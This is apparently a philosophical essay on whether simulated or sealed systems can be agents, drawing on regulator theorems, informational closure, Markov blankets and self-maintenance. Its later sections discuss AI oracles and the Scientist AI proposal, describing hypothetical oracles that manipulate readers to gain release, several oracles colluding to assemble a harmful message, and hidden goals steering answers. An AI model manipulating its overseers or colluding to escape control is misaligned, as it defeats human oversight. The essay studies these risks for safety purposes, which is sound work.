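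Some models of this kind are trivial. If two systems never interact, each counts as a model of the pair, because we can get it from the pair by ignoring the other. A sealed host is therefore a model of the host and the room together, but we can't use it to learn anything about the room.

### Beliefs about day and night

Baltieri and colleagues also connect the engineers' notion of a model with Bayesian reasoning. They interpret each state of the controller as a belief that the world is in one of the corresponding states. When the heater's clock shows 3 a.m., for example, we can interpret the heater as believing that it is 3 a.m. and the room is at 20 degrees. Each belief is a set of possible states, with no probabilities assigned. Baltieri and colleagues prove that whenever one self-contained system models another, these beliefs change consistently over time.

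The reasoner attributed to the clock is rather limited, since its observations never affect its next belief. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian notion of a model is the more general of the two, because it also covers systems that learn from what they observe.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that needs fewer assumptions. An observer first chooses a *good set*, for example all the situations in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of situations inside the good set that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. If each situation is a pair (x, y), where x is the agent's state and y is the environment's, we can interpret the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states

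ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

They prove that the agent and environment never leave R if and only if these beliefs change as a careful but possibly forgetful reasoner's would, given the agent's actions and observations. The beliefs also always imply that the goal is being met, because R lies inside the good set. In this sense, every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model of its environment.

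Even a doorstop qualifies, because we can interpret its single state as one unchanging belief about the door. A detective eliminating suspects is at the other extreme, since the beliefs we attribute to them change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues accept that their theorem covers both, but say we needn't take the doorstop's beliefs seriously. They also say that the goal and the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system.

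The environment in the theorem needn't be the one the agent is in. If a thermostat would keep a room warm, we can interpret it as having a model of that room, whether the room is real, simulated or imagined. Sealing the host therefore doesn't change the simulated thermostat's model of its simulated room. From outside, the sealed host is more like the doorstop, because we can describe it as regulating the room around it if that room stays between 19 and 25 degrees by itself.

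### Closed by a wall, or closed by knowledge

Sealing a host and setting a clock correctly both make a system's next state independent of new information from outside, but for different reasons. *Informational closure*, which Bertschinger and colleagues introduced in 2006, helps distinguish the two cases. Loosely, a system is closed if we can describe it without mentioning its environment (*Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, 2014).

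The formal version uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much learning A reduces our uncertainty about B. Let S be the system's current state, S′ its next state, and E the current state of its environment. The system is closed if

I(S′; E | S) = 0

so that, once we know S, learning E doesn't help us predict S′. That could be because E never has anything to do with the system, or because S already contains whatever E would have told us. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) measures *non-trivial* closure by the difference

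I(S′; E) − I(S′; E | S)

To see what this does, consider three devices with two states each. One copies the weather, which is mild or cold at random each hour. Another is a sealed clock that alternates between its two states and that somebody started at a random moment. The last is an identical clock in step with weather that alternates between mild and cold:

| Device | I(S′; E), in bits | I(S′; E given S), in bits | Difference |
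|---|---|---|---|
| Copies random weather | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sealed clock, started at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock in step with the weather | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both clocks are closed, but the sealed one is closed only because its wall keeps input out. Any program that runs without input is closed in the same way, including an isolated payroll program, so this kind of closure can't be what makes something an agent. The clock in step with the weather is a better candidate for autonomy. It could receive a weather report every hour and run as before, because it already has the information.

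Some measures of autonomy give a different result. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues propose measuring how much a system's current state helps predict its next one when we already know the environment's history. The sealed clock scores 1 bit, while the clock in step scores 0 because we could have predicted it from the weather alone. The researchers recommend this measure for systems that can't influence their environment, and suggest ignoring the environment when the system controls it completely. If we ignore the environment, both clocks score 1 bit. So these measures capture independence, which can come from isolation as well as from knowledge.

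A non-trivial closure score of 1 is evidence that a system has information about its environment, but not that the two are still in contact. A clock that is set to the right time and then sealed in a box scores 1, although nothing has reached it since. According to *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems* (2023), the next state of a closed system depends only on the part of the environment's information that the system already shares. If the weather's rhythm changes, the boxed clock can't regain the information they shared.

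Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, apply the idea to a learner that estimates fixed odds from repeated observations, which is close to what the mouse's tallies do. They note that Bertschinger and colleagues suggested non-trivial closure captures modelling without requiring an explicit representation inside the system. Suppose a coin toss before the run decides whether the cheese will mostly be on the left or on the right. Once the learning mouse has settled, its next move contains nearly one bit of information about which side was chosen, and knowing the side would hardly improve our prediction of that move. The mouse is therefore nearly closed towards its own world, and non-trivially so, while in the sealed run the host around it is trivially closed towards ours.

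Closure can also hold between levels of description. The 2014 paper on artificial universes calls a high-level process closed if its current state predicts its next state as well as the full underlying state does. The mouse's world is closed in this sense if we include the state of the random number generator, because knowing the voltages in the chip then wouldn't improve our predictions of where the mouse and the cheese will be. If we left the generator's state out, knowing the voltages would help, since they determine whether the mouse is about to slip.

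### Four kinds of state

The *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, starts from the question of what makes something distinct from everything around it. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, divide the world into four kinds of state:

- External states are outside the thing, such as the temperature of a room.
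- Sensory states respond to external states, as a thermometer does. Internal states don't affect them directly.
- Active states affect external states, as a heater does. External states don't affect them directly.
- Internal states are inside the thing, such as a thermostat's comparison between the reading and the target. They are linked to the outside only through sensory and active states.

The sensory and active states together form a *Markov blanket*. If we know the history of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. Friston and colleagues call a thing with such a blanket a "particle", whatever its size. Under further conditions, its most likely internal states correspond to probabilities for what is happening outside, so it looks as if it is inferring the external states. They express this with a quantity called free energy:

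free energy = error in the encoded beliefs + improbability of the particle's own states

The error is the distance between the beliefs that the internal states encode and the correct ones. It can't be negative, so for a given history of the blanket, the free energy is lowest when the beliefs are correct.

An *active* particle has active states, while an *inert* particle has none, so nothing inside it can affect the outside. A *strange* particle is an active particle whose own random fluctuations are negligible and whose active states don't directly affect its internal states. It has to infer its own actions from what it senses. Friston and colleagues describe a fish that looks to us as if it is hunting. From the fish's point of view, the water just happens to carry it to food.

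Their equations are for quantities that change smoothly, so we can borrow only their classification for a mouse that moves in rounds:

| System | Sensory states | Active states | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host, connected run | The operator's clicks | The picture on the screen | Active |
| Host, read-out run | None | The result at the end | Active, but only just |
| Host, sealed run | None | None | Not a particle in our world |
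| Learning mouse, any run | "Cheese" or "no cheese" | Left or right | Active |

The sealed host isn't even inert in this sense, because an inert particle still has sensory states. Friston and colleagues remark that if the inside and the outside were independent, we would be describing two separate systems. A real host exchanges heat with the room, so it might still count as a particle with respect to temperature. Friston's term "inert" describes how something is connected and doesn't imply that it is safe.

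The learning mouse is active but not strange. To add a point to the correct tally, it has to remember which way it chose to go, so its choice directly affects its internal states. We could rewrite it to ignore its choice and update its tallies using only the square it reached and whether there was cheese there. Its states would then at least be connected in the way a strange particle's are. This would take only a small change to the code, whether or not the network cable is plugged in.

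### Blankets around everything

Critics have called the use of these partitions "the Markov blanket trick". Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, summarises an argument by Raja and colleagues that the free energy principle applies only to systems with blankets, and that some interesting systems have none. A candle flame, for instance, is a difficult case because its boundary keeps changing. Ramstead accepts the logic but rejects the claim that such systems lack blankets. Newer proofs show that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems grow, if we allow slightly leaky blankets.

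That answers Raja and colleagues, but it strengthens the opposite objection, that we can draw these partitions around almost anything. Friston welcomes this in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019), describing blankets within blankets, from planets down to cities, brains, cells and molecules. If nearly everything has a blanket, having one can't be what makes something an agent.

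Friston and colleagues reply that a blanket only makes something a thing, and that the kind of particle it is determines whether it is anything more. They say that their typology rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because only active particles can show by their actions that they are inferring anything. I think this is only partly convincing. If we can't observe what happens inside an inert particle, we have reason to make no claims about it, but not to deny that anything is there. The standard for being active is also low, and Friston and colleagues are willing to grant a thermostat a weak, even trivial, form of sentience.

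A better reply is that once we have fixed the variables, we can't assign the labels "internal" and "external" however we like. Ramstead suggests reading them as "tracking" and "tracked". The simulated cheese may be stored in the same chip as the mouse's tallies, but it is still external to the mouse, because the tallies track the cheese and it doesn't track them. If we draw the boundary around the cheese instead, nothing inside it responds to the mouse or records where the mouse went.

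## Requiring a physically open, self-maintaining system

A simulated thermostat in a simulated room does as well on the tests so far as a real one in a hallway. Some biologists and philosophers think these tests leave out something essential, because in their view goals come from a living thing's need to take in food and rebuild its own parts to keep existing. If they are right, cutting a system off from matter and energy can end its agency, and a simulated creature may never have had any.

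### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set out the definition that *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* later adapted. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, be the active source of its dealings with them, and regulate those dealings by norms of its own. Most of their examples fail at least one condition:

- Gas in a container isn't an individual, because only the container holds it together.
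- A cell is an individual, but when substances seep through its membrane by themselves, the cell isn't doing anything, even if it benefits.
- A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting.
- A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their own tremor, but the tremor doesn't follow any norm of theirs.
- A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

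The second condition is the hardest to state. Barandiaran and colleagues ask only that an agent can sometimes change how it interacts with its surroundings, as a person does by diving off a cliff. The agent doesn't have to supply the energy for what it does, because a gliding bird is still steering when the wind supplies most of the energy. Statistics can't settle whether something meets the condition, because a person who falls off the cliff moves in nearly the same way as one who dives. In extreme cases, an agent may only be able to break off the interaction, so a snail that withdraws into its shell would be exercising agency by isolating itself.

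Their full definition describes a kind of organisation that would meet all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if removed from the network. The network depends on external conditions, and it adjusts its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of its own processes going.

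This requirement could solve two problems with the other tests. If the network holds itself together, we don't have to choose where its boundary runs. And if it can fall apart, it can fail by a standard of its own, so we don't have to pick its goal from the endless list of goals that fit its behaviour. But the solution is incomplete, because Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often has to choose whether something changes the terms of an interaction or is just another part of it.

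### A mouse that can starve

Our mouse fails this test. Its tallies stay in memory whether or not it gets any cheese, so a mouse that never ate would last as long as one that always did. The programmer decided what is part of the mouse and what counts as success. All of this is also true in the connected run, so the mouse fails whether or not it is isolated.

Suppose we give the mouse something to lose. It starts with 5 units of energy, each round costs 1, and a piece of cheese supplies 2. When its energy reaches zero, the program deletes it. A mouse that always goes left is certain to starve eventually. For a mouse that always goes right, the chance of ever starving is

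(0.3 / 0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.014

The mouse's survival now depends on which way it goes. But the programmer still imposes the norm by writing the line that deletes the mouse. Barandiaran and colleagues say we shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if all its norms come from outside.

Suppose instead that the tallies fade unless the mouse spends energy refreshing them, and that it can digest cheese only with a simulated enzyme, which decays and takes energy to replace. The tallies guide the mouse to the cheese, the enzyme turns cheese into energy, and the energy restores the tallies and the enzyme. Without cheese, this mouse falls apart on its own, with no line of code that deletes it. It seems to meet the definition as written, and it would do so on a sealed host.

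Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this. They say that agency doesn't require life, and that the processes in the network could be patterns of brain activity or social habits as well as chemical reactions. They hope that researchers will one day apply an improved definition almost automatically to a simulation with unlabelled variables to find out whether it contains an agent.

The more recent *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) seems less favorable to computational agents, because it grounds agency in autonomous systems that are far from equilibrium. A cup of tea left alone cools to room temperature, which is its equilibrium, and a living body stays out of equilibrium only by constantly using energy. The starving mouse has a number called "energy", but no heat leaves the mouse when the number falls.

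### Work and upkeep

In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) say they want a concept of autonomy that is material as well as organisational. They don't think self-maintenance is enough for autonomy. A candle flame, for example, recovers its shape after a small puff of air, but it only reacts and can't select what to do.

Moreno and colleagues' example of genuine agency is a cell that pumps ions out through its membrane. If it stopped, water would enter and could burst it. Pumping takes energy because the ions naturally drift the other way, and that energy comes from reactions that need an intact membrane around them. The cell therefore does work to maintain the structures that allow it to do work, a circular dependence they take from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli (2008) think we can speak of the first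 chemical agents once cells produce and sustain such mechanisms themselves.

On this view, we can't reproduce an organism's behaviour first and add its chemistry later. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems* that in the simplest living things, sensing and moving are metabolic processes, which we can separate from the building of the body only conceptually. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno therefore looks for the simplest material building blocks that could organise themselves into an agent.

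A related argument is about where machines come from. In a 2023 paper, Mossio and Virenque contrast organisms, which exist because of their own organisation, with machines, which exist to serve somebody else's goals. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency they seem to have reflects the people who made them. This argument is less convincing than the one from upkeep. Farmers have sometimes had children because they needed the labour, and the children were still agents. Moreno and colleagues themselves say that if people ever built a truly autonomous system, its autonomy would matter more than the fact that it was artificial.

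The argument from upkeep has difficulty with people who act against their own survival. Someone on hunger strike is clearly pursuing a goal, yet is damaging the body they need in order to act. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that people also maintain habits and social identities, and that the striker is maintaining one of those. That is reasonable, but if maintaining a political commitment is enough, it becomes harder to insist that agency requires food and heat.

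### Where the exchange has to happen

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, suggest another definition, from earlier work by one of them, Larissa Albantakis. Under this definition, an agent is an open physical system that defines and maintains its own causal borders, and its actions can originate within it. We find a causal border by looking for a set of parts whose effects on one another tie them closely together.

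All three accounts require exchange with an environment, but not the same kind:

| Account | What has to cross the boundary | Would a simulated environment do? |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Whatever the network needs to keep its processes going | Apparently, if the simulated processes really sustain one another |
| Moreno and colleagues | Matter and energy, with the system doing work to control the flow | Only in a model of an agent |
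| Juel and colleagues | Causes and effects, through sensors and actuators | Doubtful, since the system has to be physical |

Under the third definition, we would probably have to look for borders among the host's circuits, where the mouse might not be a distinct unit.

Complete isolation does remove agency from living things. The paralysed patient takes in oxygen and food and gives off heat, so by these standards she isn't isolated. If we sealed her off as completely as the idealised host, she would die.

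Even in the sealed run, the host computer is physically open because it draws current and gives off heat, but it doesn't maintain itself and can't replace a broken fan. The mouse with the fading tallies does maintain itself in the inner frame, but it can do nothing to secure the current that the host runs on. So neither one is an open physical system that maintains itself. Plugging in the network cable doesn't change this, so by the standard that Moreno and colleagues set, a program that trades real shares isn't an agent either.

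### Storms and sums

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that simulating something doesn't produce it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. He suspects that mental states depend on the brain's chemistry, just as lactation and photosynthesis depend on particular chemical processes. His argument is about understanding, but it seems to apply to agency too, since a simulated cell doesn't pump any ions.

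The usual reply is that simulating some things does produce them. If we simulate a pocket calculator and enter 7 × 8, the answer is 56, and the simulation has really multiplied. A simulated chess player can really beat us. Rain has to be made of water, whereas multiplication is a pattern that brass wheels, transistors and simulated transistors can all share. (Searle later denied that even a calculator computes anything except relative to an observer, which is close to Schweizer's view of implementation.)

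We can test which of these agency resembles by asking what we could use outside the simulation. We can use the 56 in our accounts like any other 56, but we can't water a lawn with simulated rain. Suppose we connect the learning mouse to the wheels of a robot in a real corridor, with a detector for real cheese. The robot will learn which way to go, and its choices will be made by the same code that chose between simulated squares. But the simulated cheese the mouse has digested won't charge the robot's battery.

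A computer can therefore make a choice, just as it can multiply, but it can only simulate physical upkeep, just as it can only simulate rain. A calculator that works out 7 × 8 in a locked room has still multiplied, and a simulated mouse that goes right on a sealed host has still chosen in the same sense, even though we needed a connection to demonstrate this. Searle's example of a simulated storm gives us no independent reason to think that agency needs a body. We first have to decide whether agency includes physical upkeep. If it does, simulated creatures don't have agency.

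### A square that repairs itself

Closed artificial worlds let us study self-maintenance without any physical exchange. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer did this in the Game of Life, which Dennett used for his chess player. Beer drew on the theory of *autopoiesis*, which describes living things as networks that continually produce their own parts. As Biehl recounts, he applied it to small shapes, including the glider and the block, a square of four "on" cells.

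The block is the easiest example to follow. Each of its cells has three neighbours that are on, which keep it on. If we switch one cell off, it still has those three neighbours, so it comes back on at the next step. If we switch two off, the remaining cells have only one neighbour each, and the block disappears. A single cell would go out by itself, so the block is a small network of parts that sustain one another. The glider does something similar while moving. It has five cells that are on, and every four steps it returns to the same shape one square further along a diagonal.

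Beer derives a shape's boundary from this mutual dependence, so the glider has a boundary of a kind the original mouse lacked. He then examines the glider's *cognitive domain*, the share of possible disturbances it can survive. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of this kind have found gliders quite fragile, for instance when they collide with other patterns. The block is fragile too. If a stray cell turns on at one of its corners, the block turns into a different shape, called a boat, and stays that way.

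Biehl points out that Beer gives no general rule for patterns that lose their mutual dependence for a while and then regain it, and that Beer's analysis doesn't cover goal-directedness. The analysis also leaves out energy. Biehl chose not to assume energy in his own formal universes either, and remarks that it would be "even better" if agents turned out to need energy.

### Actions caused from within

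A glider has a boundary but does very little. Juel and colleagues studied simulated creatures that do act, but whose boundaries the researchers fixed in advance. Each creature, or "animat", has up to eight on-off nodes: two sensors, two motors, and four hidden nodes between them that can store information. Blocks fall at an angle through a grid 16 squares wide and 35 high, and the animat moves sideways to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others.

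The animats evolved for 30,000 generations under three conditions, with 50 populations of 100 animats in each condition. In the first, the baseline, they had two sensors and had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. In the second, they had the same task but only one sensor. In the third, they had two sensors and the harder task of catching sizes 1 and 4 and avoiding sizes 2 and 3.

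For each movement, the researchers identified which states of the sensors and hidden nodes one step earlier had caused it. Roughly, an earlier state counts as a cause if the movement raises the probability that the state occurred, and a larger increase means a stronger cause. They then traced the causes of those causes, up to 15 steps back.

Hidden nodes made up a larger share of the causes in successful one-sensor animats than in baseline ones, though only 11 of the 50 one-sensor populations produced animats that succeeded more than 80% of the time. In animats with the harder task, sensors and hidden nodes both contributed more, so the hidden nodes' share stayed about the same. Under both more demanding conditions, the chains of causes lasted longer inside the animat, as we would expect if it needed more memory.

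This lets researchers measure "caused from within" in a simulation. The calculation uses only the animat's states and its nodes' update rule, so it would give the same result for a sealed run. It doesn't show that the animats are agents by the stricter definition, because they do nothing to maintain their borders.

The experiment also suggests that the two parts of that definition can conflict. The animats with one sensor had the most internally caused actions. If we removed both sensors, every cause we could trace would be internal, but the animat would no longer be open to its world. Losing input can therefore make a system's actions more its own by this measure. The sealed clock similarly scored well on some measures of autonomy, but requiring openness stops it from counting as an ideal agent.

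### Bodies that grow and steer

Hamon and colleagues looked for patterns that have both their own boundary and useful behaviour. They searched in Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which each cell can have any value from 0 to 1. They call a pattern a "sensorimotor agent" if it forms its own body, maintains it, and behaves effectively in its environment, which here means getting through a field of obstacles. The patterns have no sensors. An obstacle destroys any part of the body that touches it, and the pattern can respond only to the resulting change in its shape.

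The researchers searched for both the rules of the world and the starting pattern. Ten rules, with 132 adjustable numbers in total, govern how cells grow and fade. At each stage, the search program chose a target position, usually a little further away than earlier patterns had reached. It took the rules that had come closest and adjusted them gradually until a pattern got nearer to the target within 50 time steps. Later targets lay among randomly placed obstacles.

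To count as a sensorimotor agent, a pattern had to hold together, move, and survive at least 95% of its runs in an obstacle test. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) describe the test in an earlier version of the paper. It consists of 50 runs of 2,000 steps, each with 23 obstacles in random places and one more in the pattern's path. The guided search did much better than a random search that ran the same number of simulations:

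| Search | Sets of rules produced | Stable moving patterns | Passed the obstacle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 1,600 | 486 | 261 |
| Random | 117,000 | 30 | 20 |

The guided search was better mainly at finding patterns that move. Among stable, moving patterns, those from the guided search were no more likely to pass (54%) than those from the random search (67%).

The ten best patterns from the guided search withstood many conditions that were not part of the search. They nearly always survived among 48 obstacles, and they kept their shape when cells updated at random times. Fast-moving obstacles destroyed more of them. When the researchers erased part of one pattern, it grew back and moved in a new direction.

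The 2024 version of the paper calls all 486 stable moving patterns "agents". The published version calls them "solitons" and uses "sensorimotor agents" only for the 261 that passed the obstacle test.

The experiment shows that a pattern in a closed simulation can form its own body and keep it intact. The patterns arguably also have a norm of their own, since they can fall apart and they respond to damage in ways that keep them from doing so. But a defender of the physical requirement can point out that the search adjusted the simulation's laws to suit the patterns, whereas nobody adjusted the laws of physics to suit bacteria. Under the adjusted laws, the same body often grows from quite different starting shapes, so the laws partly explain its upkeep.

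The patterns can also grow new material out of nothing, since Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that their world has no food or energy and doesn't conserve mass. The researchers mention a version called Flow Lenia that does conserve mass, in which several species compete for the same matter. A defender of the physical requirement then has to say whether competing for simulated matter would be enough. If it would, the requirement is about organisation, and a sealed host could meet it. If only real matter will do, no simulation could count against the requirement, however lifelike its creatures.

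## Judging a claim that a simulation is inert

A simulation can do harm without containing an agent, for example if it wrongly shows a flood missing a town and the council therefore decides not to build a wall. So someone who thinks that agency requires real food and real upkeep can say that no simulation contains an agent, but that doesn't mean every simulation is inert.

### Three claims in one word

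People who call a simulation inert may mean that it is *empty*, with no agent inside. They may mean that it contains agents but is *cut off*, so those agents can't affect us. Or they may mean that its agents are *indifferent* to us, in that they aren't trying to change anything in our world. None of these claims shows that the simulation harms no one inside it.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence:

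| Claim | What would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Tests on a copy of the program find nothing that counts as an agent | Whether the results harm the people who use them |
| Cut off | An inspection of the host, its connections and what happens to the record | What the agents would do if someone connected the host |
| Indifferent | Copies leave our world alone in varied tests, even when changing it would help them | Side effects on us |

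Whether a simulation contains an agent depends on the definition of agency, so judging a claim that it contains none requires knowing which test the claim relies on. By the adaptation test, the learning mouse's world contains an agent but the fixed mouse's doesn't. By the standard that Moreno and colleagues set, neither does. A frozen chess program also fails the adaptation test, so "there's no agent inside" can be true of something that is very good at getting a particular result.

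We can find out whether a simulation is cut off from the outside world by examining the machine it runs on instead of the program. This is usually easier, but it doesn't show what the simulation contains. An isolated machine can run a simulated mouse that learns, or a recommender that would make people angrier if anyone saw its choices.

Indifference is the hardest of the three to establish, because we need to know what the agents would do in situations they haven't been in. It also doesn't protect us from side effects. Simulated traders may care only about simulated profits, but their trades can still contribute to a real crash if an investment fund copies them.

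### How a run reaches us

A connected run can affect us while it is going on. A run that receives no input can still affect us afterwards, in four main ways:

- Someone reads the result and acts on it.
- People use the results to decide which runs to keep or repeat.
- Developers train a model on the results.
- Someone reuses the program, or something it learned, elsewhere.

Keeping some runs and discarding others can create feedback that no single run contains. Suppose a programmer writes 1,000 simulated mice whose code varies at random from mouse to mouse but stays fixed during a run. She runs each one without input, reads the scores, keeps the best ten and makes slightly altered copies of them for the next batch. None of the mice learns anything, but after enough batches they will be good at getting cheese. If she instead keeps the mice whose printouts look most impressive, later mice will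 produce more impressive printouts, whether or not they get more cheese. The mice are then adapting to her from batch to batch, even though no mouse receives any input during its run.

Training can pass on a policy in a similar way. If developers train a robot's controller to imitate the learning mouse's record, the robot will tend to go right, although the mouse never had any contact with the robot.

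Reuse is less straightforward. If the host saves the mouse's tallies and somebody loads them into a robot, the run has affected our world. If somebody instead restarts the original code on a connected host, the earlier run has had no effect, because the code would have been the same without it. But it would be misleading to call the program inert because its first run was. The erasure at the end of the sealed run closes all four routes for that run, but doesn't limit what the same program can do in a later one.

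### What a few bits can do

In the read-out run, the simulation can affect us only through its answer. An answer of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so it can select among at most 2ⁿ courses of action. A ten-bit answer, for example, can select among at most 1,024.

The mouse's score over 1,000 rounds can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, which is just under ten bits. If we already know that the mouse always goes right, we expect a score of around 700, give or take 30, so the printout adds only about six bits of information. All six come from the ice and the cheese, because we already knew the mouse would go right. The length of the answer is therefore only an upper limit on how much an agent inside could tell us, and the actual amount may be much lower.

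Even a one-bit answer from a simulation can cause serious harm. If engineers have agreed to open a floodgate when the simulation prints "yes", one wrong bit can flood a valley. The number of bits limits how many responses an answer can choose between, but the harm depends on what those responses are. With a one-bit answer, we can consider both responses beforehand and make sure that we could accept either. This is tedious for ten bits and infeasible for a page of text. Even at one bit per character, a page of 3,000 characters has 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with 904 digits.

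Bits also add up over time. Someone who asks one yes-or-no question a day will have received one of about a million possible sequences of answers after 20 days. If each question depends on the previous answers, checking both possible answers each day doesn't show that the whole series is safe.

### Oracles

An AI *oracle* acts in the world only by answering questions, so the read-out run is a very simple oracle. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle and concluded that even a system this limited presents considerable challenges.

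An oracle with goals could choose its answers for their effect on the reader. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to be safe even in the worst case, where the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get the highest possible reward by being free of its restrictions, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to free it.

The *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". The oracle's reward must also depend only on its next answer, so that it has nothing to gain from a series of answers that are harmless individually but harmful together.

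The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose we trust any message of up to five bits, but our question has 1,024 possible answers. We could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each has 32 possible messages, all of which we consider safe, but we haven't checked whether the 1,024 combinations are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke think this is acceptable only if we can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, both oracles might gain by each contributing half of a harmful message.

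The *counterfactual oracle* can say as much as it likes, but it gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people see its answer. Occasionally and at random, there is an "erasure". The answer then goes only to an automatic system, which waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which rewards honest estimates. The oracle does best by answering with the value it would expect F to have if nobody read the answer. It has no reason to manipulate its readers, because whenever it has readers its reward is zero.

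Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If investors did see it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. Take a company that would have made 6:

- The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. Once investors read this, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.
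- An oracle that got its reward for being right after publication would do best to predict 10.5. The company would then make 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and the prediction would have made itself true.

During training, the counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero on unread answers but not on published ones. Its published predictions are wrong because it predicts what would happen if nobody read them, not because it is trying to influence readers. "Inert" can mean that a system doesn't choose its outputs for their effects, or that its outputs have no effects. The oracle is inert only in the first sense, since publishing its answer raises the company's profit by 30%.

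This design works only for questions that an automatic system can score. If we ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment to score the answer, even when nobody has read it. The design can also fail if we respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen after we read the second one's answer.

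*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future dangers, we want people to act on the predictions and so make them false. It describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning.

The counterfactual oracle is safe only if its goal is the reward its designers specified. If training has given it some other goal, the zeros may not affect what it does. Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers limits the damage whatever its goal, but also limits its usefulness.

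### Removing a pillar of agency

Another approach is to build a question-answering system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called *Scientist AI*. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system wouldn't try to please people, imitate them or cause any particular outcome.

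They describe agency as resting on three pillars, each of which comes in degrees:

- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it.
- *Affordances* are the actions available to a system, and so its scope for changing the world.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for some outcomes over others.

They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways that worry them, so removing any one would deal with most of the danger. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but no goals and very few affordances. Its only action is to report a probability, and each well-formed question has just one correct probability.

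When we judge whether a simulation is inert, a lack of affordances (ways to act on the world) is not equivalent to a lack of goals. Bengio and colleagues say that a person with locked-in syndrome has zero affordances, however intelligent they are. A program running on an isolated computer has none either. But the person would still have goals if they recovered, and the program regains its affordances as soon as someone reconnects the computer. Removing affordances therefore isolates a simulation without removing its intelligence or goals. A system without goals would still have none after we connected it, but it is much harder to check whether a system has goals than whether it is connected.

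Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. A program could repeatedly query it for what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and include the consequences in the next query. Each answer might be an honest estimate from a predictor that has no goals and keeps no memory between queries. But the loop as a whole has a goal, a memory and a way to act, so the system can contain an agent even if the predictor doesn't. Their main technical safeguard is to have another copy of Scientist AI estimate the risk of each query or answer and block those above a threshold, but they say technical safeguards won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

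Even a single honest answer can be a problem if it affects what it predicts. Suppose that "this bank will fail" and "this bank will survive" would each come true if the system published it. Accuracy alone can't decide between the two predictions. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system instead what would happen if somebody deleted its answer before anyone read it. In effect, the system answers as though it were in a sealed run, although it isn't.

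The supposition mustn't contradict what the system already knows. The probability of Y given X is

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If the system is certain that X is false, any probability conditional on X is zero divided by zero, so no answer is better than any other. A hidden goal could then influence which answer the system gives, so Bengio and colleagues want it to reject such questions.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

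The current version of the proposal concentrates on how to train such a predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. The proposal aims to isolate the training itself, so that the system is unlikely to develop preferences.

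Part of the method is to label most text as a record of what somebody said. "The bank is safe" becomes "the bank's director said that the bank is safe", and the predictor has to work out separately whether the bank is safe. The aim is for the predictor to treat people's goals and lies as things to explain, not as examples to follow.

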